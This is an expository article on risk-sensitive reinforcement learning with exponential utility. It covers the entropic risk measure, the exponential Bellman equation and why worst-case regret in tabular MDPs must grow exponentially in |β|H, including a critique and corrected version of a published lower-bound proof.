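# Risk-sensitive reinforcement learning with exponential utility: regret bounds for tabular Markov decision processes since 2020

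## What does a learner with exponential utility try to maximise?

In reinforcement learning, an algorithm called the learner uses rewards to improve its choices by trial and error. It usually aims for the largest expected total reward. But two strategies with the same expected total can differ widely in how much their results vary from run to run, and in finance, health care or robotics a bad run can matter more than a good average. Risk-sensitive reinforcement learning accounts for this variation in the objective. Its oldest form applies an exponential function to the total reward before averaging, and a parameter, β, sets how strongly the learner avoids or seeks variation. Control theorists have studied this objective since 1972. Only since 2020 have researchers bounded how far a learner falls short of the best possible result under it while the environment is still unknown. In the worst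 case, this shortfall grows exponentially with the size of β and the length of the task.

### The episodic setting

Most of this work uses a setting that Fei, Yang and colleagues (2020) adopted from the risk-neutral literature in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*. The environment is a Markov decision process (MDP), a model of sequential choice in which the current state and action determine the reward and the probabilities of the next state. The MDP is called "tabular" because it has a finite number of states (S) and actions (A), so a computer can store one entry for each state-action pair in a table.

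The learner acts in episodes of H steps, where H is called the horizon. At step h it observes the state s, picks an action a and receives a reward r_h(s, a) between 0 and 1. The environment then draws the next state from a probability distribution P_h(·|s, a). Over K episodes, the learner takes T = KH steps in total.

The subscript on P_h means that transition probabilities may change from step to step, so experience with an action at step 3 carries no information about the same action, in the same state, at step 4. The learner therefore faces HSA unknown distributions instead of SA. It also has no simulator, so it must reach a remote state by acting before it can observe what happens there.

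A policy π assigns an action to every state at every step. Running the policy for one episode produces a total reward R, called the return. R is random because the transitions are random, and it lies between 0 and H.

### The entropic risk measure

A risk-neutral learner looks for the policy with the largest E[R]. A learner with exponential utility maximises instead

V = (1/β) log E[exp(βR)], with β ≠ 0.

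The formula comes from the economics of choice under uncertainty. The utility function u(x) = (exp(βx) − 1)/β is close to x when β is near zero, bends downwards when β is negative and bends upwards when β is positive. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz (2023), in *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria*, define the certainty equivalent of a random income as the sure amount that yields the same utility. Solving u(V) = E[u(R)] for V gives the expression above. V is therefore in the same units as R, and the learner would be indifferent between receiving V for certain and receiving the random reward R.

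V is also called the entropic risk measure. In finance, that name strictly refers to −V, but Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz also use it for V, as does the reinforcement-learning literature. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz's parameter γ equals −β, so a positive γ means risk aversion.

Expanding the logarithm for small β shows what the parameter does:

V = E[R] + (β/2) Var(R) + terms of order β² and higher.

The objective subtracts a multiple of the variance when β is negative, which makes the learner risk-averse, and adds a multiple of it when β is positive, which makes the learner risk-seeking. As β → 0, the objective reduces to the expected return.

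Suppose one policy returns exactly 5 in every episode, while another returns 10 or 0 with equal odds. The first is worth 5 at every β. The second has the same mean and a variance of 25, and its worth depends heavily on β:

| β | Entropic value of the gamble | Mean plus (β/2) × variance |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1.37 | −1.25 |
| −0.05 | 4.38 | 4.38 |
| → 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.05 | 5.62 | 5.63 |
| 0.5 | 8.63 | 11.25 |

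At β = −0.5 the learner would prefer any sure return above 1.37 to the coin toss, while at β = 0.5 it would require more than 8.63. The last column is accurate for β near zero but becomes inaccurate as β moves away from zero, eventually giving values below the worst outcome and above the best one.

The two-term approximation omits the higher moments of the return, which matter most when an outcome is rare. Consider a return of 10 with probability 1% and 0 otherwise. Its mean is 0.1 and its variance is 0.99, so at β = 0.5 the approximation gives 0.35, while the entropic value is 1.81. The expectation weights the outcome 10 by exp(5), about 148, so even at 1% probability it contributes more than the 99% of episodes that return 0. Under risk aversion, a rare low return has a similarly large effect. A policy that returns 10 except for a 1% chance of 0 has a mean of 9.9, but its entropic value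 at β = −0.5 is only 8.19.

Adding a constant c to every possible return raises V by c. The learner's attitude to future risk therefore does not depend on the reward it has already collected, which is why the objective has a step-by-step recursion.

V stays on the same scale as the total reward R. Since R lies between 0 and H, exp(βR) lies between 1 and exp(βH), and taking the logarithm and dividing by β brings those limits back to 0 and H. Fei and colleagues state this as their first lemma, for either sign of β and any policy. If the learner maximised E[exp(βR)] directly, with β positive, values would run up to exp(βH) and an exponentially large loss would only reflect the choice of units. Because V includes the logarithm, an exponential factor in the loss has to come from the difficulty of learning. H is often larger than the total reward can actually be. Essakine and Vernade (2026), in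 *Tight Sample Complexity Bounds for Entropic Best Policy Identification*, use the maximal achievable return G_max, the largest total reward that can occur in one episode, which is at most H and may be much smaller where rewards are sparse.

### Before 2020: planning and convergence

In *Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes* (1972), Howard and Matheson introduced the objective to Markov decision processes under the name "certain equivalent reward". They assumed the process was known. For tasks of finite duration, they computed the best policy by value iteration, which works backwards from the last step. For endless tasks, they gave a procedure that improves a fixed policy until no better one exists.

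Exponential utility had a practical advantage over the more obvious approach of subtracting a multiple of the variance from the mean. Biswas and Borkar (2023) recount in *Ergodic Risk-Sensitive Control* that dynamic programming, which solves a long problem one step at a time, no longer applied to mean-variance criteria. The expectation of an exponential depends on all moments of the return and still permits a multiplicative form of dynamic programming. Peter Whittle developed the theory through the 1980s, and it was applied to portfolio choice and to robust control, the design of controllers for systems whose true model is uncertain.

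Q-learning keeps a running estimate of the value of each action in each state and updates it after every observed transition. Borkar (2002), in *Q-learning for risk-sensitive control*, later adapted it to the exponential objective and proved that the adapted method converges to the desired solution with probability one. Thoppe, Naskar and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Exponential Utility*, group this method with an actor-critic method (one that learns a policy and its value together) that Borkar published in 2001, and a 2008 extension by Basu and colleagues to approximate value functions. All three use the long-run average criterion, without episodes.

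A proof that a learner converges with probability one puts no limit on how long convergence takes. Fei and colleagues observe that the earlier literature on exponential utility in MDPs assumed known transition probabilities or access to a simulator, and did not analyse finite samples. In a sequel, *Exponential Bellman Equation and Improved Regret Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, Fei, Yang and colleagues (2021) add that mostly asymptotic results reveal little about how performance depends on the key parameters of the environment and the learner. For example, those results do not show how many more episodes a learner needs at β = −1 than at β = −0.1.

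### Regret

Regret makes that question precise. Write V*(s) for the largest entropic value that any policy can achieve from the initial state s, and V^π(s) for the value of policy π. If episode k starts in state s_k and the learner plays policy π_k, then

Regret(K) = Σ_k [V*(s_k) − V^{π_k}(s_k)], summed over k = 1, ..., K.

Each term is the shortfall in value of one episode's policy, regardless of the rewards it actually received. In the example above, a learner with β = −0.5 that chooses the coin toss over the sure 5 adds 5 − 1.37 = 3.63 to its regret, even if the coin comes up 10. At β = 0.5, choosing the sure 5 adds the same amount. A risk-neutral learner adds no regret with either choice.

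Because every value lies between 0 and H, regret lies between 0 and KH. A learner that never improves may have regret proportional to K. If regret instead grows like √K, the average shortfall per episode shrinks like 1/√K, so the learner approaches the optimum.

The exponential applies to the return within each episode, and regret adds up the shortfalls in entropic value across episodes. Risk aversion therefore does not make the learner explore cautiously. Even with β far below zero, it may still try a dangerous policy to learn about it, and only that policy's shortfall in entropic value enters the regret. Applying the exponential to the total return over K episodes instead would make no difference for a fixed policy and a fixed initial state. The returns would be independent, so the expected exponential of their sum would factorise, and the entropic value of K episodes together would be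 K times the value of one. But a learner's policies depend on earlier episodes, so its returns are not independent and the two calculations can give different results.

### Optimism, bonuses and visit counts

A learner that always plays what currently looks best can settle on a mediocre policy and never discover a better one. Taking occasional random actions is an inefficient way to explore. For the risk-neutral problem, *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?* (Jin et al., 2018) shows that Q-learning with this kind of exploration can need a number of episodes exponential in H, because a long run of correct actions rarely happens by chance.

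Nearly all the algorithms with good guarantees use optimism instead. The standard risk-neutral example is UCBVI (Azar and colleagues, 2017), which is the starting point for *Closing the Log Gap* (Zamir, Boone and colleagues, 2026). UCBVI counts the visits N_h(s, a) to each state and action at each step, and estimates each transition probability as the share of those visits that led to a given next state. Before every episode, it works backwards from step H to estimate the value of each action. This estimate is the action's reward, plus the average estimated value of the next state, plus a bonus, capped at the most reward the remaining steps could yield. The algorithm then plays the action with the highest estimate.

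The bonus reflects how wrong the estimate could be. By standard concentration inequalities, an average over N samples from the range 0 to H rarely differs from its mean by more than about H/√N, up to a logarithmic factor. A bonus of that size therefore keeps the estimates above the true optimal values with high probability. The shortfall of an episode is then at most the gap between the optimistic estimate and the true value of the policy played, which is roughly the sum of the bonuses for the actions taken. Trying an action shrinks its bonus, so an action that looks good only because of its bonus soon stops looking good.

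The same reasoning gives the regret. If the learner visits a state-action pair N times at a given step, those visits contribute about H(1 + 1/√2 + ... + 1/√N) ≈ 2H√N. The HK visits are spread among HSA combinations of step, state and action, and the total is largest when they are spread evenly. It is then about 2H²√(SAK), so the regret is of order √(H⁴SAK). UCBVI improves this by a factor of √H by basing its bonuses on the estimated variance of the next state's value. Those variances add up to order H² over an episode, where the crude bound would be H³.

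### The risk-neutral yardstick

The result is √(H³SAK), and no algorithm can improve on it by more than a constant factor in the worst case. *Episodic Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs* (Domingues, Ménard and colleagues, 2020) proves this with a family of hard problems. The learner starts in a waiting state and decides when to leave. It then moves down a tree of states to a leaf, where its action leads either to a good state, with reward 1 per step for the rest of the episode, or to a bad state with no reward. The two states are equally likely, except that one combination of step, leaf and action makes the good state slightly more likely. Finding that combination is like finding the best of about HSA slot machines with rewards of order H. If the rewards were of order 1, the unavoidable regret after K plays would be of order √(HSAK). Rewards of order H multiply this by H, which gives √(H³SAK).

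This is the minimax regret, the smallest worst-case regret that any algorithm can guarantee over the class. Jin and colleagues write it as √(H²SAT), where T is the number of steps. Domingues and colleagues write the same quantity as √(H³SAT) because their T is the number of episodes. If transitions were the same at every step, the bound would be smaller by a factor of √H.

With 10 states, 4 actions and a horizon of 20, and ignoring constants, the yardstick after 80,000 episodes is 160,000, an average shortfall of 2 out of a possible 20 per episode. Cutting that average to 0.2 takes 100 times as many episodes. Below K = HSA, which is 800 here, the trivial bound KH is smaller, so the yardstick is uninformative.

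Published bounds usually use the symbol Õ, which hides logarithmic factors as well as the constants that an ordinary O hides. These factors can be large. According to Zamir and colleagues, the bound for UCBVI has a factor of log(K)² under the square root. At 80,000 episodes this multiplies the bound by about 11, which raises the bound on the average shortfall from 2 to more than the trivial bound of 20. Many bounds also hold in their stated form only for large K. For UCBVI the threshold is of order S³AH³, or 32 million episodes in the example. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning*, removed the threshold and matched the smaller of √(H³SAK) and HK for every K, up to logarithmic factors. In October 2026 Zamir and colleagues removed the logarithmic factors from the expected regret for large enough K, using smaller bonuses that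 sometimes let an estimate fall below the true value.

So the risk-neutral problem is close to settled, and its regret is polynomial in every parameter. Fei and colleagues proved the first regret bounds for exponential utility in 2020, as *Regret Bounds for Markov Decision Processes with Recursive Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2023) acknowledges. Their bounds also grow like √K and become polynomial as β → 0. When β is away from zero, the bounds include a factor exponential in |β| and H, and a lower bound in their 2020 paper shows that no algorithm with regret of order √K can avoid such a factor.

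## How does exponential utility change the Bellman equation?

Measuring regret requires knowing what the best policy is. A risk-neutral planner who knows the transition probabilities finds it with the Bellman equation, which gives the value of an action in terms of the values of the states it may lead to:

Q_h(s, a) = r_h(s, a) + E[V_{h+1}(s')].

Here s' is the next state, with distribution P_h(·|s, a), and V_{h+1}(s') is the expected total reward from step h+1 onwards. No reward remains after step H, so V_{H+1} = 0. Backward induction then sets V_h(s) to the largest Q_h(s, a) in each state. This method relies on the mean of a sum being the sum of the means. Entropic values do not add in this way, but a recursion is still possible because the exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials.

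### Two forms of one recursion

Let R_h be the total reward from step h to the end of the episode. Let V_h(s) now be its entropic value, (1/β) log E[exp(βR_h)], when the learner is in state s at step h and follows a fixed policy. Q_h(s, a) is the same quantity when the learner takes action a first and follows the policy afterwards. The immediate reward is a fixed number, so it comes out of the expectation as a factor:

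exp(βQ_h(s, a)) = exp(βr_h(s, a)) · E[exp(βR_{h+1})].

By the tower property of expectations, one can average first over everything that happens after the next state and then over the next state itself. The inner average is exp(βV_{h+1}(s')), by the definition of V_{h+1}. Taking logarithms and dividing by β gives

Q_h(s, a) = r_h(s, a) + (1/β) log E[exp(βV_{h+1}(s'))].

Fei and colleagues used this additive form in 2020. Exponentiating both sides gives

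exp(βQ_h(s, a)) = exp(βr_h(s, a)) · E[exp(βV_{h+1}(s'))].

Exponentiating both sides of the risk-sensitive Bellman equation gives an equivalent equation that multiplies the exponentials of the reward and the future value instead of adding the reward to the future value. Fei and colleagues named it the exponential Bellman equation in 2021, noting that earlier work on risk-sensitive control had already studied it.

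The two forms also differ in linearity. The additive form applies an exponential to the next-state values and a logarithm after averaging, so the value of an action is no longer a weighted average of those values. In the exponential form, each exponentiated action value is a weighted sum of the terms exp(βV_{h+1}(s')), with weights exp(βr_h(s, a)) P_h(s'|s, a). A learner that does not know P_h can therefore estimate exp(βQ_h) by a plain average of exp(β(r_h + V_{h+1}(s'))) over its past visits to s and a. Later regret proofs also use this linearity.

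To find the best policy, the planner still picks the action with the largest Q_h in each state. For negative β, however, exp(βx) falls as x rises, so this action has the smallest exp(βQ_h). A risk-averse planner who works with exponentiated values must therefore take a minimum where a risk-seeking one takes a maximum. Marthe, Bounan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures*, cover both cases by maximising sign(β) · E[exp(βR)], which is equivalent to maximising V.

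### A backward step

Suppose two steps remain after the current decision, and the decision earns no reward. Action a leads with equal probability to a state that gives a reward of 1 on each remaining step, for a total of 2, or to a state that gives no reward. Action b always leads to a state that gives a reward of 0.45 on each remaining step, for a total of 0.9.

| β | E[exp(βV)] after a | E[exp(βV)] after b | Value of a | Value of b | Best action |
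|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.568 | 0.407 | 0.57 | 0.9 | b |
| → 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | a |
| 1 | 4.19 | 2.46 | 1.43 | 0.9 | a |

At β = −1, the planner chooses the action with the smaller value, which is b (0.407, against 0.568 for a). At β = 1, it chooses the action with the larger value, which is a (4.19, against 2.46 for b). An ordinary Q-learning update averages the next-state values themselves, so it would value a at 1 for every β and choose wrongly at β = −1, however much data it had.

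The planner then carries the result back one step. Suppose that at β = −1 an earlier action earns 0.5 and leads with certainty to this decision. Its exponentiated value is exp(−0.5) × 0.407 = 0.247. Taking the logarithm and dividing by β gives 1.4, the sum of the 0.5 reward and the decision's value of 0.9.

The best action switches at about β = −0.2, where a has value 0.9. Marthe, Bounan and colleagues prove that, in general, the optimal policy stays the same over intervals of β and changes only at breakpoints, and that the number of different optimal policies is finite. If the rewards and transition probabilities come from independent uniform draws, then with probability one each breakpoint changes the best action in a single state at a single step.

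For any fixed β, planning with a known model takes on the order of S²AH operations, as in the risk-neutral case.

### Why the state and the step are enough

So far the policy has been Markov, meaning that it chooses its action from the current state and step alone. With exponential utility, there is no benefit to also using the history of the episode, for instance by playing safe after collecting a good reward.

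Suppose the learner has already collected reward C. Whatever it does next, its exponentiated return will be

E[exp(β(C + R_h))] = exp(βC) · E[exp(βR_h)].

The factor exp(βC) is positive and the same for every continuation, so it does not change which continuation is best. The rest of the history does not matter either, because it does not affect the transition probabilities. By backward induction, the Markov policy from the recursion is therefore at least as good as any policy that uses the history.

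Randomising does not help either. If the learner tosses a coin to choose between two actions, its exponentiated value is the average of the two actions' exponentiated values, which is never better than the value of the better action.

Most other objectives lack this property. Suppose a learner maximizes its probability of finishing the episode with at least 2. If it reaches the decision above with nothing collected, action b always fails and action a succeeds half the time. If it arrives with 1.2, b always succeeds and a still succeeds half the time. The best action depends on C, so no Markov policy is optimal if the learner can reach the decision with either amount.

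The usual remedy is to add the collected reward to the state. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz describe this construction for general utilities and show that the extra component is unnecessary for exponential utility. Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, call the component "stock" and use it to optimise a wide range of objectives, including the average of the worst returns. Adding stock makes the state space much larger, since it can take a continuum of values.

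### Which objectives allow this kind of planning?

Marthe, Garivier and Vernade (2023), in *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes*, determined which objectives a planner can optimise by working backwards without adding anything to the state. They considered any rule s that scores a distribution of returns with a single number, such as its mean, its median or an expected utility. For each state, step and action, their planner stores the whole distribution of the reward still to come, which is more information than it could hold in practice. In each state, it selects the action whose distribution scores highest. They call s "Bellman optimizable" if this procedure finds an optimal policy in every finite-horizon MDP. If the procedure fails for a given s, any recursion that keeps less information also fails.

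A Bellman optimizable score must have two properties. The independence property requires that if one distribution scores higher than another, mixing each with the same third distribution in the same proportions does not reverse their order. The translation property requires that adding the same constant to every return in both distributions does not reverse their order either.

The proofs use small decision trees. In the one for independence, a random first step leads either to a choice between two distributions or to a fixed third distribution. A planner working backwards chooses between the two without considering the third. If mixing in the third distribution reverses their order, that choice is wrong when judged from the start. In the tree for translation, the first step gives a constant reward c before the choice. The threshold objective above fails the translation condition, as in the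 case where 1.2 has already been collected.

By the expected utility theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern, any continuous score with the independence property ranks distributions in the same order as some expected utility E[f(R)]. The translation property then determines f almost completely. Let φ(h) be the sure amount that is as good as a fair coin toss between 0 and h. Shifting all the outcomes by x must preserve this indifference, so

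½ (f(x) + f(x + h)) = f(x + φ(h)) for every x.

Differentiating twice with respect to h and setting h = 0 gives

¼ f''(x) = φ''(0) f'(x).

Since φ''(0) is a fixed number, f'' is a constant multiple of f'. If that constant is zero, f is a straight line and the objective is the mean. Otherwise f is an exponential, up to scaling and an added constant, with β = 4φ''(0). The mean and the exponential utilities are therefore the only continuous objectives that qualify, apart from those that rank every distribution in the same order as one of them.

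The theorem concerns objectives that backward recursion can optimise in every MDP, so another objective may still be easy to optimise in a particular one. It also covers only optimisation. For a fixed policy, backward recursion can compute many more quantities, including the variance of the return if the planner tracks the mean and the second moment together. But it cannot choose, state by state, the policy with the best balance of mean and variance. The theorem also assumes that a small shift of probability changes the score only slightly. Quantiles such as the median violate that assumption, but Marthe and colleagues point out that they fail the independence property anyway. The worst possible return, the limit of the entropic value as β → −∞, also violates the assumption, yet a planner can maximise it by working backwards.

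Applying another risk measure afresh at every step does not get around the theorem, because the resulting recursion is for a different objective. Suppose two independent fair coins each pay 0 or 1, and the risk measure is the average of the worst half of outcomes. Applied once to the total, it gives 0.5, because the worst half consists of totals of 0 and 1 in equal parts. Applied step by step, it gives 0, because each coin is worth 0 on its own. The entropic measure gives the same answer both ways. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, reports that under fairly general assumptions it is the only measure with a recursion of this kind whose result depends solely on the distribution of the total. This observation predates the work on reinforcement learning; Marthe and colleagues (2025) also credit Kupper and Schachermayer (2009).

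### Risk aversion as planning against an altered model

The entropic value has a second formula, with no exponential in it. Let P be the true probability distribution over episodes under a given policy, and let Q, without a subscript, be any alternative distribution. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far Q departs from P:

KL(Q‖P) = Σ Q(ω) log(Q(ω)/P(ω)), summed over all possible episodes ω.

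It is zero when Q equals P and infinite when Q allows an episode that P rules out. For negative β,

V = min over Q of { E_Q[R] + KL(Q‖P)/|β| },

and for positive β,

V = max over Q of { E_Q[R] − KL(Q‖P)/β }.

This is the Donsker–Varadhan formula. Grand-Clément gives it for risk aversion, and *InFlow* (2026), a paper on planning the use of seasonal energy storage, gives the version for positive β. The best Q in either case is the tilted distribution

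Q*(ω) = P(ω) exp(βR(ω)) / E_P[exp(βR)],

which multiplies the probability of each episode by the exponential of its return and rescales so that the total is 1. To check this for negative β, substitute Q* into the definition of the divergence and rearrange:

E_Q[R] + KL(Q‖P)/|β| = V + KL(Q‖Q*)/|β|.

A divergence is never negative, so the left side is never below V, and it equals V exactly when Q is Q*.

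The formula can be read as a game in which the planner chooses a policy and an adversary then changes the probabilities to minimize the average return plus a penalty for departing from the true probabilities. In the example at β = −1, the adversary's best reply to action a is to cut the chance of reaching the good state from 50% to 12%. This lowers the average return from 1 to 0.24, and adding the penalty of 0.33 gives the entropic value, 0.57. Action b has only one outcome, so the adversary cannot change its probability and its value stays at 0.9.

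The relative-entropy term matters as much as the altered probabilities. Under the tilted probabilities alone, a has an expected value of 0.24, so a planner maximizing that value would give it up for a sure 0.4. A planner maximizing entropic value, which includes the relative-entropy term, would keep a because its entropic value is 0.57.

As β approaches zero, the penalty for departing from P grows without bound, and the adversary leaves the probabilities unchanged. As β → −∞, the penalty vanishes, and the adversary puts all the weight on the worst episode that can occur. In between, the tilt moves probability from high-return episodes to low-return ones, and a rare bad episode can end up with most of the weight. For the policy that returns 10 except for a 1% chance of 0, the tilted probability of the bad episode at β = −0.5 is 60%.

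The game also has a step-by-step form. The divergence between two distributions over whole episodes is the sum of the divergences at each transition, averaged over the episodes that Q generates. The additive Bellman equation for negative β therefore becomes

Q_h(s, a) = r_h(s, a) + min over q of { E_q[V_{h+1}(s')] + KL(q‖P_h(·|s, a))/|β| },

where q is an alternative distribution for the next state. The adversary's best choice multiplies each transition probability by exp(βV_{h+1}(s')) and rescales, which shifts weight towards the next states with the lowest values.

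Because the adversary is penalized at each step, its past choices do not limit what it can do next, and the planner need not remember them. Grand-Clément contrasts this with the entropic value at risk, a related measure in which the adversary faces no penalty but has a fixed limit on total divergence for the whole episode. The damage it can still do then depends on how much divergence it has left, which links the steps and makes the problem harder.

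This gives risk aversion a use beyond a dislike of variation. Rearranging the formula for negative β shows that, for every alternative distribution Q,

E_Q[R] ≥ V − KL(Q‖P)/|β|.

A policy with a high entropic value under the assumed model thus keeps a guaranteed average return if the model is somewhat wrong, and the guarantee weakens as the error grows. Robust control aims for such guarantees. The textbook *Dynamic Programming* (2024) shows that the robust-control recursion reduces to the risk-sensitive one when the Kullback–Leibler divergence measures the error in the model. The guarantee covers only errors in the probabilities of events that the model treats as possible. If the model wrongly gives an event probability zero, the divergence is infinite and the inequality gives no useful bound.

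For positive β, the second player helps the first by raising the chance of good outcomes, subject to a penalty. In the example at β = 1, it raises the chance of the good state after action a from 50% to 88%. This tilt resembles the optimism that drives exploration, but an exploration bonus shrinks as data accumulate. The tilt is part of the objective, so it remains even when the learner knows every transition probability exactly.

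## Why must regret grow exponentially?

When a rare outcome dominates the entropic value, the learner must estimate its probability from the few episodes in which it occurs. Essakine and Vernade attribute the exponential growth in regret to this difficulty. A problem is therefore hard when the best action differs from the others only in how often it yields a rare high return or, under risk aversion, a rare low one. Fei and colleagues based the first lower bound on a problem of this kind, in which the learner makes one decision per episode.

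### Two actions and a rare payment

The learner starts each episode in a state with two actions. Each action leads at random to a good state, which gives a reward of 1 on each of the H remaining steps, or to a bad state, which gives no reward. Later actions have no effect. Each initial action therefore yields a total reward of H with some fixed probability and 0 otherwise, so this three-state MDP is equivalent to a two-armed bandit, a choice between two slot machines with unknown odds.

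Take β > 0 first. An action that pays with probability p has the entropic value

V(p) = (1/β) log(1 + p(exp(βH) − 1)).

Fei and colleagues give the worse action a probability p = exp(−βH) of earning a total reward of H, and the better action a probability p + Δ, where Δ is small. With β = 0.5 and H = 10, p is 0.67%, or 1 in 148. The worse action has a mean reward of only 0.067 but an entropic value of 1.38. Since exp(βR) is 148 for a rewarded episode and 1 for an unrewarded one, the one rewarded episode in 148 contributes about as much to E[exp(βR)] as the other 147 together.

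The regret follows from how small a gap the learner can detect and how much each mistake costs.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the outcome distributions of the two actions measures how much evidence one play provides on average. It is at most Δ²/(p(1 − p)), which is close to Δ²/p when p is small, so K episodes provide at most about KΔ²/p. If this total is well below 1, the learner cannot reliably tell which action is better. The learner therefore cannot reliably detect a gap of about √(p/K) within K episodes, and it chooses the worse action in a fixed share of them.

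Each mistake costs

V(p + Δ) − V(p) = (1/β) log(1 + Δ(exp(βH) − 1)/(1 + p(exp(βH) − 1))).

At p = exp(−βH) the denominator is just under 2, so the cost is about Δ exp(βH)/(2β). Multiplying by the number of mistakes, which is proportional to K, and setting Δ = √(p/K) gives, up to a constant,

K · √(p/K) · exp(βH)/β = √p · exp(βH) · √K/β = exp(βH/2) √K/β.

The exponent is βH/2 because the cost of a mistake contributes βH and the square root of p takes half of it away.

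With β = 0.5 and H = 10, exp(βH/2)/β is 24.4, so the regret is of order 24√K. Suppose the learner has 10,000 episodes and Δ is 0.041 percentage points, half of √(p/K). If it plays each action 5,000 times, it should expect about 34 rewards from the worse action and 36 from the better one. Each count has a standard deviation of nearly 6, so the counts provide almost no evidence about which action is better. Each choice of the worse action lowers the entropic value by 0.06 but the expected reward by only 0.004.

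### Why the payment has to be rare

For a general p, the hidden gap is about √(p(1 − p)/K), and the regret is about √K times the factor

(1/β) · √(p(1 − p)) · (exp(βH) − 1)/(1 + p(exp(βH) − 1)).

Apart from the 1/β, this is the standard deviation of exp(βR) divided by its mean. For a risk-neutral learner the factor is H√(p(1 − p)). With H = 10 the two compare as follows:

| Chance of payment | Factor at β = 0.5 | Risk-neutral factor |
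|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 | 5.0 |
| 10% | 5.6 | 3.0 |
| 0.67% | 12.1 | 0.8 |
| 0.01% | 2.9 | 0.1 |

At even odds, the risk-seeking learner has the easier problem. The payment dominates the expectation, so V(p) is close to H + log(p)/β and a small change in p hardly affects it. As the payment becomes rarer, the same absolute change in p matters more. Once p is far below exp(−βH), the loss from a mistake stops rising for a given Δ while the hidden gap keeps shrinking, so the factor falls again.

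The factor is largest at p = 1/(exp(βH) + 1), where it equals (exp(βH/2) − exp(−βH/2))/(2β). As β → 0, this probability tends to 1/2 and the largest factor to H/2, which is the risk-neutral case with equally likely good and bad states. At β = 0.5, the largest factor is 2.4 times its risk-neutral value for H = 10 (βH = 5), 15 times for H = 20 (βH = 10) and about 1,100 times for H = 40 (βH = 20).

### Rare failures under risk aversion

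For negative β, Fei and colleagues make failure rare instead. Each action gives a reward of H, but fails and gives 0 with probability about exp(−|β|H). The better action fails slightly less often. With β = −0.5 and H = 10, an action that fails once in 148 episodes has a mean reward of 9.93 and an entropic value of 8.62.

The same exponential factor applies whether the learner gives extra weight to rare failures or to rare high returns. Replacing every return R by H − R and β by −β changes an entropic value V into H − V, so the gap between the two actions keeps its size. Each play also provides the same evidence, so the earlier calculation still applies.

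Both actions are available in every episode, so the difficulty does not come from reaching remote states, and better exploration cannot remove it. Fei and colleagues describe the result as a trade-off between risk sensitivity and sample efficiency. Risk sensitivity concerns the randomness of outcomes, which more data cannot reduce, while sample efficiency concerns how much data the learner needs to learn about the environment. Here, the more weight the objective gives to a rare outcome, the more data the learner needs to estimate its probability.

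### The first exp(|β|H) episodes

Regret never exceeds KH, so an exponential lower bound can hold only once K is large. The derivation above assumes that Δ is no larger than p, which requires K to be at least of order exp(|β|H). At |β| = 0.5, exp(|β|H) is 148 for H = 10 and 485 million for H = 40.

With fewer episodes, regret can grow in proportion to K. Suppose β > 0, one action never gives a reward, and the other gives one with probability 1/K. Even a learner that always plays the better action has about a 37% chance of seeing no reward in K episodes, and it cannot tell the actions apart until it sees one. So for any algorithm, at least one of the two ways to assign these rewards to the actions makes it play the worthless action in at least 18% of episodes on average. The other action is worth about H − log(K)/β, which is 26 out of a possible 40 when β = 0.5, H = 40 and K = 1,000.

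### Testing the published proof

The theorem of Fei and colleagues gives a larger bound than the derivation above. It states that, for sufficiently large K and H, the expected regret of any algorithm is at least of order

((exp(|β|H/2) − 1)/|β|) · √(T log T), with T = KH.

Compared with √K, this has an extra factor of √(H log T), and the two-action problem supports neither the H nor the logarithm.

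The H enters in the last line of the proof, where √(K log K) becomes √(T log T). Liang and Luo (2022) point out in *Bridging Distributional and Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Provable Regret Bounds* that this step is invalid. Fei and colleagues justify it on the grounds that (exp(|β|H/2) − 1)/|β| is at least of order H. That inequality could turn the exponential factor into a power of H, but it cannot add another √H while keeping the exponential factor. Liang and Luo's corrected version keeps the logarithm, with √(K log K).

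The logarithm has a separate problem. Fei and colleagues take it from a result in *Bandit Algorithms*, a textbook by Lattimore and Szepesvári. It shows that a learner choosing between two fixed actions whose outcomes have KL divergence D plays the worse one at least about log(K)/D times, once K passes a threshold that depends on how close the actions are. Fei and colleagues choose a gap of order √(p log(K)/K), which shrinks as K grows, so K may never pass the threshold. They also state the result for any policy, although it requires an algorithm that performs well on every bandit. For example, a learner that always plays action 1 makes no mistakes when action 1 is better.

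The logarithm in the lower bound is wrong for this problem because known bandit algorithms have smaller regret. Since log(1 + x) ≤ x, the entropic regret on these bandits is at most (exp(|β|H) − 1)/(|β|H) times the ordinary regret in expected reward. The MOSS algorithm (Audibert and Bubeck, 2009) has ordinary regret of order H√K on every two-armed bandit with rewards between 0 and H, so its entropic regret is at most of order ((exp(|β|H) − 1)/|β|) · √K. For fixed β and H, a lower bound that grows like √(K log K) eventually exceeds this, so it cannot hold for all large K.

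Two inequality signs in the appendix are also reversed, but the corrected inequalities still imply the lines that follow. Two of the three NeurIPS reviewers of Fei and colleagues' paper wrote that they had not checked the proofs.

### A proof without the logarithm

A standard two-point argument proves the exponential bound with √K alone. For β > 0, it compares two versions of the problem. In version A, action 1 yields a reward with probability p + Δ and action 2 with probability p. Version B swaps these probabilities. Let p = exp(−βH) and Δ = ½√(p(1 − p)/K), where p ≤ 1/4 and K ≥ exp(βH)/4, which ensures that Δ ≤ p.

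1. The KL divergence between the learner's K-episode histories in A and B is at most KΔ²/(p(1 − p)) = 1/4, whatever algorithm it uses.
2. By Pinsker's inequality, the probability of any event differs between A and B by at most √(KL/2), which is about 0.35.
3. In each episode, the chance of playing action 2 in A plus the chance of playing action 1 in B is therefore at least 0.64. Both plays are mistakes, so in at least one version the learner errs in 32% or more of the episodes on average.
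4. Each mistake costs at least 0.4 · Δ(exp(βH) − 1)/β.

Multiplying the number of mistakes by their cost gives

expected regret ≥ (1/20) · ((exp(βH/2) − 1)/β) · √K

in at least one of the two versions. Reversing the returns, as above, gives the same bound for negative β.

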